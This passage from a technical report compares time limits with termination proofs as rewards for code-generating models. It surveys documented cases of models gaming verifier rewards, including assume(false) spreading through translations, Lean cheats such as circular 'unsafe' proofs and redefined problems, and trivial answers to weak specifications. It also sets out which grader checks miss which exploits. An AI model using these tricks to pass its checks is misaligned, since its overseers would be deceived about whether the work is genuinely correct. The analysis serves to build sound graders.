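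The rules in Gobra's current documentation close the gap that Furniss found. According to Gobra's *Ghost code*, programmers must prove that ghost functions terminate, and Gobra rejects ghost loops that have no termination measure. Gobra's *Pure functions* adds that ghost code may call an ordinary function only if it is marked as pure, and pure functions also need a measure. Furniss's Gobra program breaks this rule because its ghost statement calls an ordinary function that is not pure. The annotation `decreases _` could reopen the gap if Gobra accepted it on an endless ghost function, because Gobra would then assume without proof that the function terminates.

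It is less clear whether KeY and Dafny have fixed their gaps. Furniss tested KeY 2.10.0 and Dafny 3.8.0. The two programs are only about a dozen lines each, so anyone who bases a reward on a later version can adapt them to its syntax and check whether the verifier still accepts them.

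## Where time limits and termination proofs disagree

A program passes a time limit if it finishes the chosen tests soon enough on the machine that runs them. It passes a termination check if there is a proof that it finishes on every permitted input, however long it takes. A program can therefore pass either one and fail the other, and either result can be the more useful one.

| Program | Time limit | Termination check | More useful verdict |
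|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program on an overloaded machine | Fails | Passes | Termination check |
| Loop that counts to 2⁶⁴ | Fails | Passes | Time limit |
| Faulty binary search, if every test has the answer 0 | Passes | Fails | Termination check |
| Working program for which the model finds no proof | Passes | Fails | Time limit |

### Correct programs that miss the time limit

A timeout leaves open whether the program would have returned the right answer. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured how often it would have. They took programs that had timed out on LiveCodeBench problems and ran them again with 100 times as much time. The results varied with the tests used in training and with whether the model could use tools:

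| Result with 100 times the limit | Share of timed-out programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 16–40% |
| Still timed out | 42–68% |
| Ran out of memory | 5–14% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 1–11% |
| Other errors | 1–8% |

For models that reasoned without tools and trained on all the tests, about 35% of the timed-out programs passed with more time. About 9% of attempts at hard problems hit a time or memory limit, so roughly 3% of those attempts were correct but too slow.

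The programs that still timed out may include endless loops, and a longer run could not settle whether they do. Zheng and colleagues asked a language model whether each unresolved program was merely slow or also contained an error, but its answers are weaker evidence than a finished run. After both steps, they counted 5% to 32% of the original failures as errors and the rest as correct but slow.

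Whether it is wrong to reject a slow program depends on the task. Programming contests set time limits so that inefficient methods fail. If the task only asks for a correct answer, it is a mistake to reject a correct program for being slow.

Such rejections become more common as the limit gets tighter. Chambon and colleagues applied several limits to the same LiveCodeBench answers from a 7-billion-parameter model:

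| Time limit | Attempts that pass | Share of the 10-second passes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 44.2% | 0% |
| 5 s | 43.6% | 1% |
| 2 s | 42.0% | 5% |
| 1 s | 40.1% | 9% |
| 0.5 s | 37.2% | 16% |
| 0.1 s | 30.6% | 31% |

A tight limit also makes the verdict depend on the machine. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on the machines that were training the model, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. Isolated machines gave steadier results, but new timings still differed from old ones by a fixed shift of about 53 milliseconds. Correcting for drift between sessions raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

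A 53-millisecond delay will hardly ever change the outcome under a 10-second limit. But it amounts to at least half the measured time in 75.9% of the LiveCodeBench test runs, so it can easily decide the outcome under a 0.1-second limit. Chambon and colleagues also simulated pairs of programs in which one was 20% slower. On short tests with random delays of around 100 milliseconds, a time limit identified the faster program only about 55% of the time. Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked better, because the delays partly cancelled out.

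*AuraForge* (2026), a paper on security tests for training coding agents, found the same problem on tasks about denial-of-service attacks. Its generated test suites wrongly rejected 18 programs, 9 of them because of limits on time or memory. On some runs, these limits even rejected the fix that the software's developers had adopted. *AuraForge* suggests checking that the program refuses the harmful request, or limiting the amount of work it does instead of its running time.

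*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that failing correct code can harm training, and suggests that the model then abandons correct algorithms. The errors in that experiment came from faulty tests, not time limits, but a correct program that times out gets the same low score.

### Choosing a limit that leaves something to learn

A grader that only needs to stop endless loops can use a generous limit. A limit that is meant to reward speed has to be tight but achievable. Chambon and colleagues compared three points at which a time constraint can enter:

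- **Before the run**, the grader chooses which tests to use, for example by keeping only those that human solutions finish within 2 seconds on average.
- **During the run**, it stops the program at a limit, which may be fixed or come from human running times.
- **After the run**, it ranks the program's recorded times against those of human solutions.

It is easy to set limits from human running times badly. Suppose three human programs take the following times, and the limit on each test is the median:

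| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| Program B | 2 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Program C | 3 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Median | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |

Each program exceeds the limit on one test. A reward that requires every test to finish in time would reject all three, even though the limits came from these same programs. A safer method is to first choose a group of good human-written programs, then set each test's limit to the slowest time in that group. Here that gives 3 seconds per test, and all three programs pass.

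Chambon and colleagues tried both methods. When they set each limit at a percentile of the human times for that test, the share of correct programs was roughly 17% to 27% lower than in comparable runs. They stopped these experiments after 5,000 of the planned 10,000 steps because in too many groups, every attempt earned the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. One reason may be that even good programs can miss a limit somewhere, as in the example above.

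Limits based on a group of human programs worked better, provided the group was large enough. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 10,000 steps:

| Time constraint during training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, no reward for speed | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Fixed limit of 2 s | 46.6% | 22.1% |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 s | 47.3% | 29.4% |
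| Limits from the best 80% of human solutions | 45.0% | 29.3% |
| Limits from the best 20% of human solutions | 39.2% | 26.6% |
| Must rank in the top 30% after the run | 46.2% | 31.3% |

Better tests account for most of the small gains in correctness over the first row. The larger gains in speed depend on the constraint. Ranking gave the best result, but a well-chosen fixed limit came close and needs no human running times during training.

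New tests can also make an old time limit too strict. For one problem, all 17 human solutions in the collection passed the original tests, but only 2 passed after Chambon and colleagues added generated tests, because the new inputs took so much computation that correct programs timed out. They therefore filter out correctness tests that cause many such timeouts. Without such a filter, the reward would have counted almost every correct method for that problem as a failure.

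### Programs that hang only outside the tests

If every test has the answer 0, the faulty binary search passes them all almost instantly, so a tighter time limit would not reveal the fault. Dafny and Lean reject it without running any tests, because the gap between `lo` and `hi` does not always shrink.

More varied tests would probably expose this fault. A sorted array of five different numbers has six possible answers, and the search halts only when the answer is 0. If all six are equally likely, the chance that ten independent tests all have the answer 0 is (1/6)¹⁰, or about 1 in 60 million.

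Rare hangs are harder to find by testing. If a random input triggers a hang with probability q, k tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Hoare's division program hangs only when the divisor is 0. If the tests choose the divisor at random from 0 to 999, q is 1/1000, and 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the hang. A termination proof covers this case because it has to hold for every permitted divisor.

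Stronger tests expose timeouts in code that weaker tests accept. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, ARBITER, to judge a program and write an input that breaks it. One of their test collections contains 1,046 contest submissions that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input another user found. ARBITER broke about half of them. At least 11.8% of its successful inputs caused a timeout, and on a separate set of hard olympiad problems the share was 29.9%. These figures don't measure how common such faults are in accepted code, because the first collection contains only faulty programs and the second includes many that had already failed the official tests.

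Most of these timeouts may come from slow programs rather than endless loops. At a billion steps per second, for instance, a loop of 40 billion steps would miss a 10-second limit but finish in 40 seconds. Larger inputs expose this kind of slowness well, and *AutoCode* (2025) builds them to catch inefficient solutions that pass weak tests, which it describes as a common issue. But size alone would not expose the fault in the division program, which hangs on a specific value.

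Weak tests also affect what a model learns to write. Zheng and colleagues trained one group of 32-billion-parameter models on all the tests and another only on tests with inputs of up to about 1,000 characters. On the full tests for hard problems, 17.3% of attempts by the short-input group hit a time or memory limit, compared with 8.7% for the group trained on all the tests. The short-input group made fewer other errors, so the two groups solved almost the same share of LiveCodeBench problems overall.

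The size of the test inputs mattered more than the number of tests. Models trained on the original CodeContests collection hit a limit on 28.9% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% for models trained on CodeContestsPlus, which has fewer tests but a wider range of input sizes. *AceReason-Nemotron* also reports a sudden drop in test accuracy after problems with weak tests entered the training data, and suggests that the model may have learned to ignore rare cases or write brute-force solutions.

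### Programs that provably stop but take too long

Requiring a termination proof does not discourage brute-force programs. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), the task is to compute the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers, modulo 10⁹ + 7. A language model wrote a program that goes through every pair. The program passed two sets of tests with short lists but was too slow for the official tests.

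A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion pairs. A faster program can use the identity

```
sum of all pairwise products = ((sum of the numbers)² − (sum of their squares)) / 2
```

and go through the list once. Both methods meet the same specification, and both use only simple counting loops, for which Dafny needs no termination measure from the programmer. A verifier reward would score them equally once their correctness proofs succeed.

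Much slower programs can also pass a termination check. A loop that counts from 0 to 2⁶⁴ has the measure 2⁶⁴ − i, which falls by 1 at each iteration, but at a billion iterations per second it would run for about 585 years. Ackermann's function, which Dafny also accepts, can take far longer. Ack(4, 2) is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, a number with 19,729 digits. The defining equations reach this result by adding 1 at a time, so computing it directly takes at least roughly that many calls.

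A natural-number measure limits the number of passes, as in the repaired binary search. A lexicographic measure, such as the pair for Ackermann's function, does not directly give a limit, because the second part can take any value whenever the first part decreases.

Breen and colleagues show that slow but verified programs are common in practice. They compiled their verified Dafny solutions to Python and ran them on the original contest tests:

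| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 programs failed with a wrong answer, but 83 (65%) exceeded the time limit. Breen and colleagues give two reasons. Their specifications generally don't cover efficiency, so the model can choose a slower method that is easier to verify. Dafny's sets and maps can also be slower than Python's, so some programs might have passed in another form. The results do not show how many failures each cause explains.

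### Programs that stop but have no proof

Nobody has found a proof that the Collatz loop terminates. More often, a proof exists but the model fails to find it. DafnyBench, a collection of 782 verified programs, tests for such cases. The benchmark removes the assertions and invariants from each program, and the model must restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program again. Every program originally had a proof, so a failure means the model missed a proof of a correct program.

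The best system from Breen and colleagues, which received repeated feedback from the verifier, succeeded on 725 programs and failed on 57, or about 7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind this system, failed on 31.5% with only one attempt. Letting GPT-5.5 add its own lemmas raised its success rate in the same feedback system from 88.9% to 92.0%.

The task is harder when the model must write the program as well as the proof. Breen and colleagues verified solutions to 56.4% of the problems in their new collection of 250 contest problems, compared with 11.6% for single attempts by GPT-5.5. They verified solutions to 28% of the hardest 50. Some of the failed attempts were probably correct programs that lacked a proof, and others were wrong.

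It is hard to tell from these results how much of the difficulty comes from termination. Breen and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were failed termination checks. DafnyBench tests the search for termination measures only indirectly, because it removes assertions and invariants but seems to leave any `decreases` clauses in place, and Dafny can guess many other measures itself.

Even counting the verifier's messages could mislead, because Dafny reports a termination failure for the earlier loop that runs while i ≠ n, although only the invariant i ≤ n is missing. A clearer experiment would take verified programs for which Dafny cannot infer the measure, remove only the decreases clauses, and count how often a model restores them.

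### Requiring both

A grader could require a proof of total correctness and also require that the program pass its tests within a time limit. The proof requirement would rule out the faulty binary search whichever tests were used, and the time limit would catch the brute-force program if the tests included long lists. A program that is proved correct and is slow only on untested inputs would still pass.

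The drawback is that a good program has to pass two checks, and each sometimes rejects good programs. Of the 200 easy and medium problems from Breen and colleagues, 127 had a verified solution, but only 38 had one that also passed the contest tests. Rewarding only programs that meet both conditions would therefore make rewards much rarer, and a developer might have to start with easier problems or looser limits to keep a training signal.

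A termination proof makes a timeout easier to interpret because it rules out an endless loop. A grader can rerun the program with a longer limit knowing that the run will eventually end, although the new limit might still be too short. The grader can also save time by running the tests first and sending only the programs that pass to the verifier.

Another option is to include a limit on the amount of work in the specification. For the repaired binary search, let s be the number of passes completed so far. Each pass at least halves the gap between `lo` and `hi`, so this invariant holds:

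```
(hi − lo) · 2ˢ ≤ n
```

A new pass begins only if hi − lo is at least 1, which means 2ˢ ≤ n at that point. For a million elements, s is then at most 19, so the search makes at most 20 passes. In Dafny, s can be a ghost variable, which adds nothing to the running time.

This proof gives the same result on a busy machine as on an idle one, and it covers inputs that the tests don't include. It would also reject a search that checks a million elements one by one, which an ordinary termination proof accepts. But someone has to choose a suitable bound for each task, and the proof involves powers and multiplication, which are often hard for automatic solvers. Because the bound counts only passes, it would also miss a slow pass unless the proof counted the work inside it too.

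## How models have exploited missing or unchecked termination

Two research teams report that language models got past a verifier by exploiting missing or unchecked termination, but neither says how often. Researchers who looked at exploits more closely found mostly simpler ones, in which models told the verifier to assume something false or met specifications that required almost nothing.

### Infinite loops after `assume(false)`

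*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus, together with their specifications and proofs. The system added accepted translations to a pool and showed the model a random selection from it in later prompts, without changing the model's weights. A fake translation that got into the pool could therefore lead the model to write more of them.

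The system normally filters out such fakes. To see how much the filters mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the system on 100 programs. At first, one translation contained `assume(false)`, a statement programmers use to debug proofs. It makes the verifier treat a falsehood as true, so the verifier accepts any code after it, whatever the specification. Soon the model was using the statement in all its translations.

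The trick could spread so fast because prompts include examples from the pool. If 10% of the pool contains the trick and each prompt shows five random examples, about 41% of prompts (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one copy. Translations that use the trick also pass far more easily than genuine ones, so their share of the pool keeps growing.

After the researchers blocked the statement, the model turned to other exploits. Some translations had trivial specifications, and others used a rare debugging statement that allows infinite loops. An endless loop is partially correct for any postcondition, so it allows any postcondition to be proved, as `assume(false)` does. When run, however, a program with `assume(false)` continues and can return a wrong answer, while one with an endless loop never returns.

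The evidence for this exploit is weak. Aggarwal and colleagues mention the infinite loops only in the caption of an illustration and give no count. The model is from 2024, and Verus now requires a termination measure for loops by default. However, the model moved on to new exploits once the easiest one no longer worked, so if a verifier reward leaves termination unchecked, a model may start to exploit this only after its developers have blocked easier exploits.

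### Circular proofs in Lean

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a case from the reinforcement learning of a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs of mathematical theorems. The original grader rewarded a proof if the file compiled without errors or gaps and still contained the target theorem. The model could edit everything else in the file, because genuine proofs often need extra imports and helper lemmas.

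Around step 80 of training, the share of proofs that passed shot up. The team investigated and found that the model was exploiting the grader. They then wrote a parser that turns each Lean file into a syntax tree, a structured description of its parts, and compared the trees of the generated proofs with those of the original problems. This revealed nine patterns of cheating:

- Four change the problem. The model can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, redefine a concept that the theorem uses, alter a definition that comes with the problem, or give Lean a false rule for a notion such as divisibility.
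- Two add assumptions, through an axiom or a global variable.
- Two interfere with how Lean reads the file. The command `#exit` makes Lean ignore everything after it, and new syntax or macros can change what a line means.
- One uses `unsafe` or `partial` to avoid Lean's termination check.

Some of these exploits require only a small edit. For example, one Putnam competition problem is about numbers that divide 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. If the problem took 2025 from a separate definition called `year`, the model could change that definition to 15. The difference would then always be 0, which every positive number divides, so the theorem would be easy to prove.

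The team added the new check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They also took a version of the model trained with the old reward and one trained with the new reward, and had each write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | New reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and comparison of the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
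| Both of these and the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

Under the old standard, the first model solved 97.6% of the problems and the second solved 68.6%. With the syntax-tree check, the first solved 27.9% and the second 48.7%. The version that cheated on most problems came only 20 training steps after the surge began.

The parser rejected 713 of the first model's proofs that had passed the old checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not break this number down by pattern, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were due to `unsafe` or `partial`. The parser still rejected 203 proofs from the second model, possibly because that model had already learned some of the tricks by step 80, when its training with the new reward began.

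### Why this fools the grader but not Lean

The shortest version of the `unsafe` trick is a single line:

```
unsafe def claim : 0 = 1 := claim
```

In Lean, a statement is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. This line declares `claim` as a proof of 0 = 1 and uses `claim` itself as the proof. This is the same circular argument as in the Dafny lemma `Anything`, which called itself to prove that 0 equals 1. The team's longer example has two `unsafe` definitions that rely on each other, one of which has the name and statement of the Putnam problem.

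What Lean does with the circular argument depends on the keyword:

| Declaration | Lean's response |
|---|---|
| `theorem claim : 0 = 1 := claim` | Rejects it, because the recursion never ends |
| `partial def claim : 0 = 1 := claim` | Rejects it, because nobody has shown that the type has a value |
| `unsafe def claim : 0 = 1 := claim` | Accepts it, but no theorem may refer to it |

`partial` by itself cannot produce a fake proof, because the missing value would already be a proof of the statement. It can still hide a program that never returns.

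With `unsafe`, Lean accepts the definition, but the kernel never accepts 0 = 1 as a theorem. A reader or grader would conclude that 0 = 1 had been proved only if they treated successful compilation as a proof.

A grader is open to this trick if it checks only that the file compiles without gaps and that the target's name and statement are unchanged. The `unsafe` version meets both conditions, provided the comparison ignores the change from `theorem` to `unsafe def`. A grader can close this loophole without a parser by adding a theorem of its own at the end of the file:

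```
theorem final : 0 = 1 := claim
```

Lean rejects this line because `claim` is unsafe. However, the extra theorem does not help against the patterns that change the problem. If the model has redefined `year`, the grader's theorem also uses the new definition.

This case involves proofs of mathematical theorems, so no program ran forever. In a task that asks for a program, the same lack of checking could let through a function that hangs.

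### Easier rewards in Dafny

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write verified Dafny. Training used 618 tasks and validation used 265, all from Vericoding, a benchmark of more than 12,000 verification problems in several languages. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed to compile. It also received 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

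The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan's summary describes this as an increase from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the figures are not shares of verified programs, because programs that only compiled also contributed. Let v be the share that Dafny verified and b the share that only compiled:

```
v + 0.1·b = 0.581   and   v + b ≤ 1
```

At the peak, v must therefore have been between 53.4% and 58.1%. Before training it was at most 2.2% and may have been 0.

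Tan examined the programs that the training software had logged at every checkpoint for five validation tasks. Much of the apparent progress came from poor specifications. One task asked for the solution to a packing problem, but its postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the right answer, and the model called it. Tan also noticed that the model increasingly wrote programs that compile but don't verify, which the reward of 0.1 encourages.

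None of the main patterns involves termination. But five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set, and looking at the same five at every checkpoint doesn't make the sample larger. If a termination exploit had appeared in 10% of the tasks, there would still have been about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five randomly chosen tasks contained it.

Dafny's rules also make the exploit harder than in Lean or early Verus, because a model has to mark both the loop and the method with `decreases *`. Where the specification is weak, returning 0 takes one short line and earns the same reward, so a model gains little from a more elaborate exploit while such tasks are common. Tan's result therefore doesn't show that termination exploits would remain rare without the weak specifications.

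The checks on the reward might not have caught an added `decreases *` either. Tan defines a strict success as one that preserves the whole specification, including any termination annotations that come with the task. As described, though, the reward check only compares `requires` and `ensures` clauses and looks for named bypasses, which don't include `decreases *`. The automatic checks in Breen and colleagues' system had the same gap.

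### Better tasks and a penalty for bypasses

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny tasks in Vericoding for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification expressed the intended problem, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. The first run's tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Only 196 of the 677 tasks derived from APPS passed, though some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy.

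On the filtered tasks, the average validation reward for single attempts rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The comparison with 0.581 suggests how much the first model had gained from easy or badly specified tasks, but the filter removed both kinds, so the comparison can't show how much came from each.

In a later run, Tan gave a 30-billion-parameter model up to four attempts at each task and showed it Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of validation tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan also introduced a score of −0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing verification, while a failed build still scored 0.

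The lower score makes a difference under GRPO when a group contains both failed builds and a bypass. Suppose one of four programs verifies honestly, two fail to build and one contains a bypass. Treating each as a single attempt, the advantages before scaling are:

| Score of the bypass | Honest success | Each failed build | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the first run | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
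| −0.5 | 0.875 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| 1, if the grader misses it | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With a score of 0, training discourages the bypass no more than an honest failure, while a score of −0.5 discourages it five times as strongly. But if the grader misses the bypass, training encourages it as much as the honest solution. Tan reports how often the model produced malformed answers and failed builds, but these rates don't show how often it received the penalty or whether it found bypasses that the grader didn't detect.

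### How many accepted solutions are fake

Tan defines a hack rate as the share of solutions that pass the verifier but fail a stricter check. The same calculation also applies to other results, including those in *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *ALGOVERI* asked models to write and verify 77 textbook algorithms, such as heaps and graph searches, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. When a verifier accepted a solution, a second language model judged whether it implemented the requested algorithm.

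| Model and task | Passed the basic check | Passed the stricter check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, old reward | 999 of 1,024 | 286 | 71% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, new reward | 702 of 1,024 | 499 | 29% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, AlgoVeri in Lean | 18 of 77 | 9 | 50% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, AlgoVeri in Dafny | 43 of 77 | 31 | 28% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, AlgoVeri in Verus | 20 of 77 | 19 | 5% |

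The shares are not directly comparable because the stricter checks look for different things. The parser for LongCat-Flash-Prover looks for forbidden changes to a Lean file. The judge in AlgoVeri also rejects honest programs that use a simpler method than the task requested. For example, a task may call for a data structure with a particular optimisation, which the model may omit because the specification doesn't require it.

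Zhao and colleagues name two kinds of failure: using a simpler algorithm, and cheating with `sorry`, which leaves a gap in a Lean proof, or with `assume` followed by a contradiction. They don't mention termination exploits. They also don't say how many rejections were of each kind, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from cheating.

These studies show that unchecked termination is a real loophole, but they don't measure how often models exploit it. The exploits that clearly spread or dominated were `assume(false)` in the unfiltered Verus translations and weak specifications in Tan's inspected tasks. None of the studies tests whether models learn to write code that hangs when a grader leaves timeouts out of the training update, so this remains a prediction from the advantage formula.

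### What each defence misses

Graders mostly use four kinds of automatic check against these exploits. They can search for banned words, keep the model from changing the specification, ask Lean what kind of declaration each name refers to, or list the axioms behind a theorem. The table shows how each would deal with five exploits:

| Exploit | Banned words | Fixed specification | Declaration kinds | Axiom list |
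|---|---|---|---|---|
| `decreases *` added to a Dafny method | Catches it if listed | Catches it | Lean only | Lean only |
| `unsafe def` in place of a theorem | Catches it if listed | Catches it if the keyword is also fixed | Catches it | Misses it |
| `partial` helper that never returns | Catches it if listed | Misses it | Catches it only by following every call | Misses it |
| Changed definition of `year` | Misses it | Catches it if the definition is also fixed | Misses it | Misses it |
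| Fuel with a conditional specification | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Checking for **banned words** is easy, but it works only if the list is complete. The filter in AlphaVerus searches for trivial preconditions, `assume(false)`, and an attribute that exempts code from verification. A model can get around a search for `assume(false)` by assuming another contradiction, such as `1 == 2`, as some solutions in AlgoVeri did in effect. Banning `assume` altogether is safer. In Lean, a model can also define new syntax that disguises what a line does. A parser avoids mistaking a word in a comment for a command, but someone still has to decide which constructions to forbid.

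**A fixed specification** is especially effective in Dafny at preventing a model from opting out of termination checking. In the format that Tan adopted from Vericoding, the model returns its helper definitions and its implementation in separate fields, and the grader inserts them into the original file. If the method's heading lies outside those fields, the model can't add `decreases *` to it. Dafny then rejects the method if its body or any helper it calls uses `decreases *`, because the heading would need it too. A fixed heading doesn't give this protection in Verus, where a function can call an exempt helper without being marked exempt itself.

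A grader can detect the circular Lean proof by checking the target's declaration kind, because Lean records it as an unsafe definition, not a theorem. A `partial` helper is harder to find because the function that calls it doesn't need to be marked `partial`. The grader has to follow every call from the program and also look for replacements made with `implemented_by`.

**An axiom list** can miss circular definitions and partial functions. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the special axiom that stands for `sorry`, which exposes invented axioms and gaps in the proof. But the circular definition `claim` depends only on itself, so its list can be empty. A partial function is not an axiom, so a theorem about a program that calls one can still have a normal list.

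A language model acting as a judge can notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a program that ignores its input. It can also miss obvious faults. AlphaVerus uses such a judge to compare the specification of each translation with the original. One of the examples that Aggarwal and colleagues print as a translation has the wrong specification. The Dafny original computes a sequence R that starts at 0. At each n, it subtracts n from the previous value if that value is greater than n, and otherwise adds n. The Verus version promises n(n + 1)/2 instead:

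| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, R(n) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Translation, n(n + 1)/2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The two agree up to n = 3 and then diverge. The translation also contains a loop that counts from 0 to n, with a correct termination measure, but the loop has no effect on the result. Verus correctly accepted the program, which meets the specification in the file. Only comparing the translation with the original could have revealed the error.

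The judge in AlgoVeri has a different weakness with termination. It checks whether a program implements the intended algorithm, and the faulty binary search differs from a correct one only by a missing "+ 1". If the verifier has checked only partial correctness, the judge could easily miss the endless loop.

The last row of the table is the hardest case because the model doesn't need to break any rule. For example, if the specification for the search with fuel from the section on Lean requires only that any result `some r` be the right index, both the faulty search and a function that always returns `none` meet it. Both are ordinary Lean definitions with genuine proofs that need no suspicious axiom. A judge would find the faulty search much harder to recognise as useless.

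Tan would presumably class this as a weak specification, since the task allows a trivial answer. But the missing requirement is that the program finish, and a Dafny task whose own heading includes `decreases *` lacks it too. Studies that sort exploits by form may therefore count some missing termination requirements as weak specifications.

AlphaVerus has a filter that suits this case better than any check on the finished program. It gives a model only the specification and asks up to 32 times for a trivial solution, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts any of these solutions, the system discards the translation. For the search with fuel, this filter would probably find `none` quickly. A task designer could then repair the specification by requiring a result for every sorted array. The filter might miss some exploits, but a grader could also run the submitted function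 on a single test. One test is enough to catch `none`, which is always wrong because every sorted array has a right answer between 0 and n.
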